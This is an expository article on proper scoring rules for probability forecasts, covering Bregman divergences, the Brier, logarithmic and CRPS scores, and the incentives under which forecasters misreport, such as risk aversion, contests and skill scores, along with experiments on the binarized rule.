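The cost of reporting p instead of q is the gap between the surface and the plane:

d(p, q) = G(q) − G(p) − Σ G′ⱼ(p)(qⱼ − pⱼ)

Mathematicians call gaps of this kind Bregman divergences, after Lev Bregman, who used them in a 1967 paper on optimization. The table gives the function, score and divergence for four rules, with the Brier score on its original scale.

| Score | G(p) | S(p, i) | Divergence d(p, q) |
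|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Σ pⱼ² − 1 | 2pᵢ − Σ pⱼ² − 1 | Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² |
| Spherical | √(Σ pⱼ²) | pᵢ / √(Σ pⱼ²) | √(Σ qⱼ²) − Σ pⱼqⱼ / √(Σ pⱼ²) |
| Logarithmic | Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ | ln pᵢ | Σ qⱼ ln(qⱼ/pⱼ) |
| Zero-one | largest pⱼ | 1 if i had the highest forecast probability, otherwise 0 | largest qⱼ, minus the q of the outcome that p favored |

For the Brier score, the slopes are G′ᵢ(p) = 2pᵢ, and Σ pⱼG′ⱼ(p) is 2Σ pⱼ². The general formula then gives Σ pⱼ² − 1 + 2pᵢ − 2Σ pⱼ², which is the score in the table. For the logarithmic score, G is the negative of the entropy. Its slopes are ln pᵢ + 1, so Σ pⱼG′ⱼ(p) = G(p) + 1, and everything cancels except ln pᵢ. With two outcomes, the logarithmic curve becomes vertical at both edges. As the report approaches 1, the tangent gets steeper and its height at the left edge falls to minus infinity, which is the score for being certain and wrong.

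The spherical score, which came out of psychology in the 1960s, treats the forecast and the belief as vectors of probabilities. The expected score is the length of the belief vector times the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is highest when they point in the same direction. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the only forecast that points in the same direction as the belief is the belief itself. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 expects a score of 0.762 from reporting 0.7 and 0.729 from reporting 0.9.

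In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) considered losses of the form |y − p|ʳ for a yes-or-no event and found that only r = 2, the squared error used in the Brier score, gives a proper rule. The absolute error, r = 1, is equivalent to the linear score.

The Brier score also has a symmetric divergence: forecasting q when the true distribution is p adds as much expected penalty as forecasting p when the true distribution is q. Savage showed that with two outcomes every symmetric divergence of a proper rule is a multiple of (p − q)². The economist Reinhard Selten made symmetry an axiom in 1998, arguing that if one of two theories is right and nobody knows which, the wrong one should receive the same penalty either way. Together with three further axioms, symmetry singles out the Brier score. Under this score, calling an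 event impossible when its chance is 1% adds the same expected penalty as giving a 1% chance to an impossible event, though someone who has to insure against the event would hardly regard the two errors as equal. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds an infinite expected penalty and the second adds about 0.01.

The zero-one score is the percentage-of-correct-calls rule for any number of outcomes, and it is proper but not strictly proper. With two outcomes, G is the larger of q and 1 − q, so its graph is a V. The right arm is the tangent line for every report above 0.5, so all those reports earn the same scores. At the corner, where the forecast is exactly 0.5, the rule that gives half a point for a tie corresponds to a horizontal subtangent.

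### A score as a mixture of decisions

The curvature of G also has a practical meaning. Suppose someone can take precautions against rain. Taking them unnecessarily leads to a loss of c, and being caught in the rain without them leads to a loss of 1 − c. If the chance of rain is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c with precautions and q(1 − c) without them, so precautions are the better choice exactly when q is greater than c. Someone with c = 0.05 should therefore take precautions whenever the chance of rain is above 5%, while for someone with c = 0.8 the threshold is 80%.

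In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that essentially every proper score for a yes-or-no event adds up costs like these over all thresholds c, with some weight w(c) on each:

S(p, 1) = S(1, 1) − ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c)w(c) dc

S(p, 0) = S(0, 0) − ∫₀ᵖ c·w(c) dc

If it rains after a forecast of p, each person whose threshold c is above p loses 1 − c because they took no precautions. If it stays dry, each person whose threshold c is below p loses c because they took unnecessary precautions.

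For a smooth rule, differentiating the tangent formula with respect to p, with q set to 1 or 0, shows that S(p, 1) rises at the rate (1 − p)G″(p) and S(p, 0) falls at the rate pG″(p), so the weight w(c) is the second derivative of G at c. (The 2005 version of Gneiting and Raftery's paper has −G″ here, which is a sign error, since the second derivative of a convex function is never negative.) For the Brier score of a single event, the weight is 2 at every threshold. For the logarithmic score it is 1/[c(1 − c)], which equals 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and 101 at 0.99. The zero-one score puts all its weight on the threshold 0.5.

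Buja and colleagues give a short proof that a rule of this form is proper. A forecast p leads someone to the wrong decision only if their threshold lies between p and q. A forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 0.9 does no harm to people with thresholds of 0.4 or 0.95, who would act the same way on either number. Someone with a threshold of 0.8 takes precautions that are not worth their cost, and the expected loss is c − q, or 0.1. Adding up these losses gives the divergence:

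d(p, q) = ∫ |c − q|·w(c) dc, over the thresholds between p and q

The integral is zero when p = q and never negative. With a constant weight of 2 it equals (p − q)², and with the logarithmic weight it equals the KL divergence. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds, however short, carries some weight, because any misstated probability then leads to wrong decisions at thresholds that carry weight.

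### The only smooth local rule

Statisticians call a rule local if it uses only the probability given to the outcome that occurred, as the logarithmic score does. With three or more outcomes, the Brier and spherical scores are not local. Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill proved in 1966 that the logarithmic score is the only smooth proper rule that is local in this case, and José Bernardo extended the result to densities in 1979.

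The proof needs only the rule for finding a maximum. Suppose that S(p, i) = fᵢ(pᵢ), where each fᵢ is a smooth function, and that the forecaster's belief gives every outcome a positive probability. If the forecaster starts from an honest report and moves a small probability d from outcome 2 to outcome 1, the expected score changes by about

d[q₁f₁′(q₁) − q₂f₂′(q₂)]

This has to be zero. Otherwise the forecaster could improve the expected score by moving a little probability in one direction or the other. Writing x for q₁ and y for q₂,

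x·f₁′(x) = y·f₂′(y)

With a third outcome to absorb the remaining probability, x and y can vary separately as long as their sum is below 1. Hold y at 0.1 and let x run from 0 to 0.9. The right-hand side does not change, so x·f₁′(x) must have the same value over the whole range. Smaller values of y extend the range as close to 1 as one likes. If the constant is a, then f₁′(x) = a/x, and f₁(x) = a ln x + b₁. The same argument applies to each of the other outcomes and gives the same a, so

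S(p, i) = a ln pᵢ + bᵢ

Strict propriety requires a to be positive. The added term bᵢ depends only on the outcome, so it does not affect what the forecaster should report.

With two outcomes the argument fails, because y must equal 1 − x and cannot vary independently. If both outcomes use the same f, the condition requires only that x·f′(x) have the same value at x and at 1 − x. Many functions satisfy this, including the Brier score for a single event, f(x) = −(1 − x)², which gives x·f′(x) = 2x(1 − x). The Brier score is local here because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other.

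The same formula is improper for three outcomes. Suppose the score is −(1 − pᵢ)² and a forecaster believes that a cold, normal and warm month have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An honest report has an expected score of −0.400, but a report of 0.61, 0.36 and 0.03 has a higher one, −0.387. The Brier score avoids this by also penalizing the probabilities assigned to outcomes that did not occur.

*In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) shows that, with three or more outcomes, any strictly proper local rule is logarithmic if the score rises with the probability given to what happened, even without assuming smoothness. With two outcomes, even a rule with sudden jumps can meet these conditions. McCutcheon's example adds steps to the Brier score at 1/3 and 2/3. In Schervish's terms, the steps are extra lumps of weight on the decisions with those two thresholds.

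For continuous quantities, other rules also count as local if the definition is widened to let the score use the slope and curvature of the forecast density at the observed value, as well as its height. The best known is the Hyvärinen score, which as a loss for a single quantity x is the second derivative of ln p(x) plus half the square of its first derivative. Multiplying the density by a constant leaves both derivatives unchanged, so a modeler can use this score without knowing the factor that makes the total probability equal 1. Waghmare and Ziegel note that this factor is often too hard to compute, and that score matching, a training method built on the Hyvärinen score, underlies many recent advances in machine learning.

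### The argument for ignoring the other probabilities

The uniqueness theorem favors the logarithmic score only if locality is desirable, and one reason to want locality is fairness. Suppose two students assign probabilities to the four answers of an exam question. One gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.5 to a single wrong one. The other gives 0.45 to the correct answer and divides the rest equally among the other three. Their Brier losses are 0.500 and 0.403, so the second student gets the better mark despite giving the correct answer a lower probability. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, warns that students are likely to find such a result unfair.

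The logarithmic score also agrees with Bayes' rule, by which an observation favors the theory under which it was more probable, by a factor equal to the ratio of the two probabilities. The difference between the two theories' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of that ratio. Any rule that also uses the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur can give the better score to the theory that the evidence disfavors.

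McCutcheon adds a case in which the other probabilities seem irrelevant. Someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy thinks that the die, if rolled, has one chance in three of showing a six, and Beatrice thinks it has one in two. The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier loss over the three outcomes (heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six) is 0.140, and Beatrice's is 0.135. Amy's loss is higher only because they disagree about the die, which nobody rolled.

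The Brier score can also rank two forecasters differently depending on whether their forecasts are scored separately or together. McCutcheon imagines one forecaster who gives rain a probability of 1/2 in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo, and another who gives 1/3 and 4/5. Both treat the two cities as independent, and it rains in both. When each city is scored separately and the losses are added, the second forecaster has the lower loss, 0.484 against 0.500. When the four possible combinations of weather are scored as a single forecast, the first forecaster does better, with 0.750 against 0.844. The logarithmic score gives the same total either way, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The same property makes it practical for very large sets of outcomes. A knockout tournament with 64 players can unfold in 2⁶³ ways, but the logarithmic score needs only the probability that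 the forecaster gave to the actual winner of each of the 63 matches.

### The argument for crediting near misses

A forecaster who expects 20 degrees when the temperature is 21 has done better than one who expects 5, and many users would like the score to reflect this. Suppose a month turns out cold. One forecast gave cold, normal and warm the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gave them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both forecasts get the same logarithmic score. They also get the same Brier score, which does not depend on the order of the categories.

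The ranked probability score, which the meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced in 1969, does distinguish them. Here it adds the Brier losses for two yes-or-no events, whether the month is cold and whether it is cold or normal. The total is 0.26 for the forecast that put 0.4 on a normal month and 0.41 for the one that put it on a warm month. The score is strictly proper because each Brier loss is strictly proper for its own event and the probabilities of these events determine the whole forecast.

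The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, one of the six scores in the test on pressure forecasts, does the same for a real-valued quantity, with an integral over all thresholds in place of the sum. Let F(t) be the forecast probability that the quantity is at most t. If the observed value is x,

CRPS(F, x) = −∫ (F(t) − 1{x ≤ t})² dt

where 1{x ≤ t} is 1 if x is at most t and 0 otherwise. If the true probabilities are Q(t), misreporting them costs ∫ (F(t) − Q(t))² dt on average, which is zero only if F and Q agree. The score is strictly proper for all distributions with a finite mean.

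An equivalent formula shows how it handles distance. Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast. Then

CRPS(F, x) = ½E|X − X′| − E|X − x|

Here E is the average over these draws. The last term penalizes the forecast for its average distance from what happened. On its own it would be improper, because the forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on a median. The term with X and X′ counters this by raising the score as the forecast spreads out. If the forecast puts all its probability on 10 degrees and the temperature is 13, the score is −3, the negative of the absolute error. If the forecast is an even chance of 10 or 14, the score is −2 + 1 = −1.

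The CRPS also has practical advantages. It does not require a density, so forecasters can apply it directly to a handful of weather-model runs, and it has the same units as the quantity being forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as the most popular score for real-valued quantities in meteorology.

Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, consider outcomes that form a network rather than lie on a line, such as the people among whom an epidemic may have started, or the categories of an image classifier. Confusing a golden retriever with a Labrador is a smaller mistake than confusing it with an elephant. Researchers often score such mistakes by the number of steps between the top guess and the truth, but that score is improper. Hilfiker and colleagues instead replace |X − x| and |X − X′| in the CRPS formula with a distance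 between points of the network. Their Resistance score treats the network as an electrical circuit and uses the resistance between two points as the distance. It becomes a multiple of the Brier score when every outcome is linked to every other, and the ranked probability score when the outcomes form a chain.

Bernardo rejected this approach for scientific conclusions and held that only the probability near the true value should count. Gneiting and Raftery call that view "subject to debate", and the ordered case weakens the example of Amy and Beatrice. In that example nobody rolled the die, but when a month turns out cold, everyone learns that it was not warm. The forecast of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 had given "not warm" a probability of 0.9, and the other forecast only 0.6, so anyone deciding whether to prepare for a warm month had reason to prefer the first. The case for locality is stronger where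 the categories have no order and users care only about which one occurs. Even an apparent order can be disputed. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against using the ranked probability score for football results, where it treats a draw as lying between a home win and an away win.

### Why proper rules disagree about imperfect forecasts

The Brier and logarithmic scores differed slightly over rain forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8, but they can disagree much more. Suppose a river floods in 10% of weeks of a certain kind. For those weeks, one forecaster always gives a flood a probability of 1%, and another always gives it 20%.

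| Forecast of flood | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (true probability) | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| 0.01 | 0.0981 | 0.470 |
| 0.20 | 0.1000 | 0.362 |

The forecast of 1% has the better expected Brier score, and the forecast of 20% has the better expected logarithmic score. These expectations are exact, so collecting more weeks of data makes the disagreement more certain.

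The forecast of 1% leads people with thresholds between 0.01 and 0.10 to the wrong decision. A farmer with a threshold of 0.05, for example, leaves the cattle by the river at an expected cost of 0.095, when moving them would have an expected cost of 0.045. The forecast of 20% does the same to people with thresholds between 0.10 and 0.20. A shopkeeper with a threshold of 0.15 closes at an expected cost of 0.135, when staying open would have an expected cost of 0.085. Neither forecaster is therefore better for everyone. The Brier score weights the two kinds of user equally, while the logarithmic score gives a weight of about 21 to the farmer's threshold and 8 to the shopkeeper's.

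The same happens with continuous quantities. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) uses four strictly proper scores to compare two imperfect normal forecasts of an outcome that follows the standard normal distribution, and finds that the scores do not all rank the same forecast higher. It also cautions against concluding from this example that some scores always favor wider distributions and others narrower ones.

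If two forecasters both report the correct probabilities given what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed forecaster never has a worse expected score under any proper rule. The extra information splits the days on which the less-informed forecaster would say 30% into days with higher and lower probabilities that average 30%. Because the average height of a convex curve at several points is at least its height at their average, this split cannot lower the expected score. The forecaster with the barometer therefore beats the one who always gives the long-run rate under every strictly proper rule, and does no worse under any proper rule.

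*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) tests this with simulated forecasters. LowInfoLucy, ModInfoMuli and HighInfoHannah each make the best use of the information they have, with Lucy having the least and Hannah the most. PessimisticPenny and OptimisticOmar have the same information as Hannah but state the wrong probabilities. The logarithmic score and the CRPS both correctly ranked Hannah first and Muli ahead of Lucy. The linear score, which is improper, ranked Penny first.

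Real forecasters can rarely be ordered this way, since each may know things the other does not and make errors of their own. Even so, different strictly proper rules often rank them similarly. Bickel compared scores for 1,030 Stanford students who, over five years, had answered multiple-choice exams with probabilities. The correlation between the students' ranks under the Brier and logarithmic scores ranged from 0.906 to 0.999 on individual questions and was 0.991 on the whole exam. In an earlier experiment with 72 people forecasting stock prices, the correlation was only 0.864 after averaging over ten sessions. Even when the correlation is high, some individuals' ranks can change greatly from one rule to the other, which matters if the score determines a prize or a grade.

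### Choosing a rule

The disagreement between rules shrinks as forecasts improve. For a yes-or-no event and a smooth rule, reporting a probability p close to the true probability q adds about ½w(q)(p − q)² to the expected penalty, where the weight w depends on the rule. Every strictly proper rule therefore gives small errors a small penalty, and the choice of rule mainly determines where between 0 and 1 an error of a given size is penalized most. When larger errors are unavoidable, *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) finds no clear criterion in the literature for preferring one proper rule to another. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* instead considers which kind of imperfect forecast is preferable.

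If the forecasts serve a known purpose, the weights can be chosen to suit it. A hospital that treats patients whenever their risk exceeds 25% gains little from a score that weights thresholds near 99% most heavily. Buja and colleagues propose a family of weights, w(c) = c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1), which gives the logarithmic score at α = β = 0 and, apart from a constant factor, the Brier score at α = β = 1. If α and β grow while α/(α + β) stays at 0.25, the weight concentrates around the hospital's threshold. The rule remains strictly proper for any finite α and β, so the true probabilities still get the best expected score. Buja and colleagues expect tailoring the weights to help most with simple models that have systematic errors, such as linear ones, because a flexible model may come close to the right probabilities everywhere. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic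 forecasts*, likewise find that fitting a model to the score used to evaluate it helps more when the model is further from the truth, provided that the model and the score are compatible.

Sometimes the probabilities are only an intermediate step. To estimate the effect of a medical treatment from patient records, statisticians often weight each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received. A treated patient who had a 1% chance of treatment counts as 100 patients, but if a model puts the chance at 0.5%, the same patient counts as 200. An error of half a percentage point would barely change the weight of a patient whose chance was 50%.

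Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks*, derive a score for estimating treatment effects. They bound the error of the estimated effect from above in terms of the true and estimated probabilities, and use the bound's curvature at the true probability as the weight w. This weight is about 42,000 times as large at a probability of 1% as at 50%, while the logarithmic score's weight is about 25 times as large. In their benchmarks, models trained with this score estimated treatment effects more accurately than models trained with the logarithmic score.

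## When a forecaster gains by reporting something other than its belief

A strictly proper rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster's sole aim is to maximize its expected score. Most people also dislike risk, and many forecasters care more about beating their rivals than about their score. Either motive can make it best for a forecaster to report something other than its belief, as can a training reward that adds another term to a computer program's score.

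### Risk aversion

Suppose an employer pays a forecaster one dollar minus the squared error, and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7. Economists describe risk aversion with a utility function in which each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. This forecaster's utility is the square root of the payment.

| Report | Pay if it rains | Pay if it stays dry | Expected pay | Expected utility |
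|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.910 | 0.510 | **0.7900** | 0.8820 |
| 0.65 | 0.878 | 0.578 | 0.7875 | **0.8837** |
| 0.60 | 0.840 | 0.640 | 0.7800 | 0.8816 |

The honest report gives the highest expected pay, but a report of 0.65 gives higher expected utility, and expected utility is highest at 0.653. Lowering the report works like buying insurance, because the forecaster gives up some pay on wet days, when pay is high, in return for more on dry days, when it is low.

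Under any smooth proper rule, raising the report r a little increases the pay for rain in proportion to 1 − r and reduces the pay for dry weather in proportion to r. The forecaster values each change according to the marginal utility u′, which is the worth of a little extra money at that level of pay. At the best report the two effects cancel, so

r/(1 − r) = q/(1 − q) × u′(pay if it rains)/u′(pay if it stays dry)

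The reported odds are therefore the believed odds multiplied by a ratio of marginal utilities. For a forecaster who is indifferent to risk, the ratio is 1 and the report is q. In the example the ratio is about 0.81, which lowers the odds from 2.33 to 1.88. The same forecaster would report about 0.83 if it believed 0.9. An employer who receives a report of 0.65 cannot tell whether the forecaster believes 0.65, or believes 0.7 and dislikes risk.

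Small stakes reduce the distortion if the forecaster thinks of the payment as an addition to existing wealth. With ten dollars already in hand and a utility equal to the square root of the total, the best report is 0.696. In 2009 Theo Offerman and three colleagues proposed another remedy, correcting the reports afterward. They suggested asking people about events with known probabilities, measuring how far their reports deviate from those probabilities, and adjusting their other reports accordingly. This takes extra time, and it works only if people treat risk the same way in both sets of questions.

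### Paying in chances of a prize

Under the binarized scoring rule, a forecaster earns a better chance of winning a fixed prize for a better forecast, instead of more money. Hossain and Okui described the rule in a 2009 working paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, and published the final version in 2013 as *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. After the event, the experimenter draws a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the forecast's squared error is below that number, so the chance of winning is 1 minus the squared error.

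A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports it has a 91% chance of the prize if it rains and a 51% chance if it stays dry, or 79% overall. Reporting 0.65 lowers the overall chance to 78.75%. If winning has utility W and losing has utility L, the expected utility is

L + (W − L) × (chance of winning)

If the forecaster prefers winning to losing, W − L is positive, and the honest report is best because it gives the highest chance of winning. The shape of the utility function does not matter, because only two payments are possible and the forecaster cannot trade a higher payment in one case for a lower one in the other. Franklin Allen proposed a version of paying in lottery tickets for yes-or-no events in 1987, before the binarized rule. Hossain and Okui extended the idea to other quantities, such as means and medians, and showed that it also works for many people who do not maximize expected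 utility, provided they always prefer a higher chance of the prize.

The proof requires that the loss never exceed the largest possible value of the random number. Squared error meets this requirement, but logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so an experimenter cannot binarize it without restricting which reports are allowed.

The forecaster also must not have a stake in the event. Suppose a farmer believes the chance of rain is 0.7, and a prize would be worth twice as much to the farmer in a drought. The farmer's best report under the binarized rule is then 0.54, because understating the chance of rain makes the prize likelier when it is most useful. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1995 that no scoring rule can solve this problem unless the experimenter knows the forecaster's utility function completely. (A forecaster whose announcement can change the event has a further reason to misreport.)

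Hossain and Okui tested their rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw on a computer the colors of 100 balls in an urn and reported the chance of drawing a particular color. After ten practice rounds, each student gave one paid answer under the binarized rule and one under the quadratic rule, which pays money according to the squared error. The root mean square error was 10.3 percentage points under the binarized rule and 13.0 under the quadratic one. More risk-averse students tended to give answers closer to 50% under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized one, as the theory predicts. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same advantage for the binarized rule when each participant faced only one of the two rules.

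### Do the incentives make people more honest?

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) varied what participants knew about the binarized rule to test whether knowing the payments makes people more truthful. Comparing two payment rules shows only which one gives better reports. The researchers told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer would select a red urn over a blue one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and asked them to report the chance of red. The prize was $8. Each student answered this question in ten rounds, and each version of the experiment had about 60 students.

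All the students read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. In the full-information version, the screen also showed the two chances of winning for any report they considered, and feedback after each round showed the chances they had earned. A second version added a calculator that combined the two chances into one. In a third, the students read how the experimenters would award the prize but saw no numbers, and in a fourth they read only that accuracy would give them the best chance. Danz and colleagues counted any report that differed from the stated chance as false.

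| What students knew about the payments | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance was not 50% | Of which toward 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3 points |
| Full information and calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9 points |
| Description without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8 points |
| General assurance only | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8 points |

Information about the payments nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Confusion about the question cannot explain the difference, since the students with the least information mostly repeated the stated chance correctly. In another version, students started with only the assurance but learned after each round the chances their reports had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

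Economists had earlier suspected that risk aversion caused reports too close to 50% under the quadratic rule. Here the students' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. Students may have misreported partly because doing so barely lowers the chance of winning. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80% has an 84% chance of winning with an honest report and 83% with a report of 70%. The lower report reduces the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. A student who doesn't weight those figures by 80% and 20% may think the change worthwhile. A report of 50% gives a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it is, and some students wrote afterward that they chose it for this reason. The calculator removed the bias toward 50%, but false reports remained common.

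Danz and colleagues asked 162 people to choose among the pairs of winning chances without asking about their beliefs, and most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance. The quadratic rule had a similar problem. False reports rose from 25.6% to 39.2% when participants saw the payments. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) studied another common method, in which people in effect state the lottery they would consider as good as a bet on the event, and also found more false reports after revealing the incentives.

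Such errors can affect the conclusions of research. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of confidence and competition, asking students how likely they were to rank first in a group of four at adding numbers. When students weren't given details of the payments, men put their chance 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. When students were given the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. But the samples had only 74 and 68 people, and the difference between the gaps has a standard error of about 8 points, so this is much weaker evidence than the urn experiment.

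Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalyzed the original data and confirmed that reports were pulled toward 50%. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to repeat the experiment with 140 new participants but recruited only eight.

Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, reached a different conclusion with students at Ohio State University. Under the binarized rule with the payments shown, 96.6% of individuals gave the right answer for a jar with 12 red balls out of 20, and 84.8% did so for a coin flip. Without the payments, the figures were 92.1% and 93.7%. Participants also answered in pairs, and the researchers read their chat messages for signs of deliberate misreporting. Only 8 of the 61 pairs under the binarized rule ever reported something other than a belief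 they had stated. Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh screen, with its slider and small display of the true chance, made mistakes more likely. They caution against calling their result a failed replication because so much else differed. Their two easy questions also had answers of 60% and 50%, which left little room for a pull toward the middle, while the Pittsburgh students faced chances as low as 20% and as high as 80%.

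In another version, Healy and Kagel used the linear score, under which a participant who believes 60% does best by reporting 100%. About 90% of individuals still answered 60%. Honest answers are therefore weak evidence that a payment rule works, because many people tell the truth even when they could expect to earn more by lying.

Healy and Kagel recommend a price list instead. Each row offers a choice between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1% to 100% down the list. The row where someone switches from the event to the stated chance reveals their belief, and the experimenter pays out one row at random. The list is an example of Schervish's mixture of decisions with equal weight on every threshold, so it has the same mathematics as the Brier score. But participants can consider one row at a time and never need to combine chances. However, the incentive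 to report truthfully is weaker. Misreporting a belief of 70% as 60% reduces the chance of winning by half a percentage point, compared with one point under the binarized rule.

In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), Danz and colleagues conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods for eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports. They suggest asking for less information. If a researcher only needs to know which outcome someone thinks is most likely, a prize for a correct guess is simple and gives no reason to hedge.

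In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon (2021) found that a flat fee, which doesn't reward accuracy, gave the same average accuracy as the binarized rule when participants reported probabilities they had been given. Less-educated participants did better with incentives, though, and Burdea and Woon suggest that understanding the task and making an effort may matter more than whether the rule prevents dishonesty.

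Strict propriety makes it optimal for a forecaster to report its current belief, but doesn't guarantee a strong incentive to improve that belief. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5, and studying the weather maps would move that to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chance. If it is paid one dollar minus the squared error, studying raises its expected pay from 75 to 76 cents. If it is paid a dollar for correctly predicting whether it will rain, studying raises its expected pay from 50 to 60 cents, a gain ten times as large. The second rule is proper but not strictly proper, though adding a small Brier payment would make it strictly proper. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) choose rules to maximize the gain from effort, and find that standard ones such as the quadratic rule can fall far short of that maximum.

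### Contests with one prize

Maximizing the chance of having the best score in a contest is different from maximizing the expected score. Suppose two forecasters both believe that the chance of rain is 0.7. If both report 0.7, they tie, and each has an even chance of the prize. If one reports 0.71 instead, that forecaster wins whenever it rains, which has probability 0.7, and its expected Brier loss rises by only 0.0001. The other can respond with 0.72, and the only pair of reports that neither would want to change is 1 and 1, which reveals only which outcome the forecasters think is more likely.

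Adding more questions to a contest does not necessarily make honest reporting the best strategy. Suppose 100 people forecast 20 independent events, each with a 70% chance of happening, and 99 of them report 0.7 every time. If the last forecaster does the same, they have a 1% chance of the prize. If they report 0.71 every time instead, they win outright when at least 15 of the events happen, which has a probability of 42%. Real contestants disagree more, but in a large field the winner usually needs luck as well as skill, and more extreme forecasts give luck a larger role.

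Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler (2007) modeled such motives in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*. Their forecasters care about their own score and about beating a rival. Such a forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than it believes, whether the rival is honest or also competitive. As a result, forecasters with perfectly calibrated beliefs can look overconfident. A reader who knows how strongly they compete can correct for the exaggeration, but one who takes the reports at face value will be overconfident too. Lichtendahl and Winkler also propose joint scoring rules, which divide business between the forecasters so that honest reports are optimal again.

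Waghmare and Ziegel note that the public forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use the Brier and logarithmic scores, respectively. A participant on either site who cares mainly about finishing first has the same reason to exaggerate as a contestant, even without a cash prize.

Organizers who can award only one prize can restore honesty by choosing the winner partly at random. Jens Witkowski, Rupert Freeman and colleagues (2018) designed such contests in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. For one event and n forecasters, with scores between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins with probability

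1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − average score of the others)

These probabilities add up to 1. As in the binarized rule, each forecaster's chance of winning the prize rises linearly with their own score. Their report cannot affect the other scores, so the best report is the one with the highest expected score.

The drawback is that the better forecaster often loses. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7, and one forecaster reports 0.7 while the other reports 0.5. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.04, so the better forecaster wins 52% of the time. If both still reported honestly, giving the prize to the higher score would select the better forecaster 70% of the time. With 100 forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2%. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no other contest that makes honest reporting optimal selects the better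 forecaster more often.

Their design for many events holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honest reports remain optimal if learning the outcome of one event would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. This condition would fail for election results in neighboring states. As the number of events grows, the probability of selecting the best forecaster approaches 1, but slowly. If each of the two forecasters above repeated its report for many independent events, the lotteries would need about 1,700 events to select the better one with 95% probability. Comparing honest forecasters' total scores directly would need about 60.

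*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo et al., 2021) proved that the number of events the lottery design needs grows like n log n, where n is the number of forecasters. The paper also showed that this number grows only like log n with methods from online learning, which make the chance of winning depend smoothly on the scores so far. Under these methods, however, honesty is only approximately optimal, so a contestant may gain by misreporting slightly but not by exaggerating greatly.

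### Skill scores

Even a forecaster with no rivals and no dislike of risk can gain from a false report if someone converts a proper score into an improper one. Weather services often do this by using skill scores to compare forecasts from different places or seasons. The reference forecast is usually the long-run frequency, and for the Brier loss the formula is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average loss)/(reference forecast's average loss)

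A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, and one who only matches the reference forecast gets 0. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper.

A forecaster can gain by misreporting because the skill score's denominator, the reference forecast's loss, depends on the outcome. Suppose the long-run frequency of rain is 30%, and a forecaster believes that the chance today is 70%. The reference forecast of 30% has a loss of 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. Dividing by these losses makes errors on dry days count more than five times as heavily as errors on rainy days. For a single forecast, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected skill of −0.76, while the best report is 0.3, which matches the reference and has an expected skill of zero.

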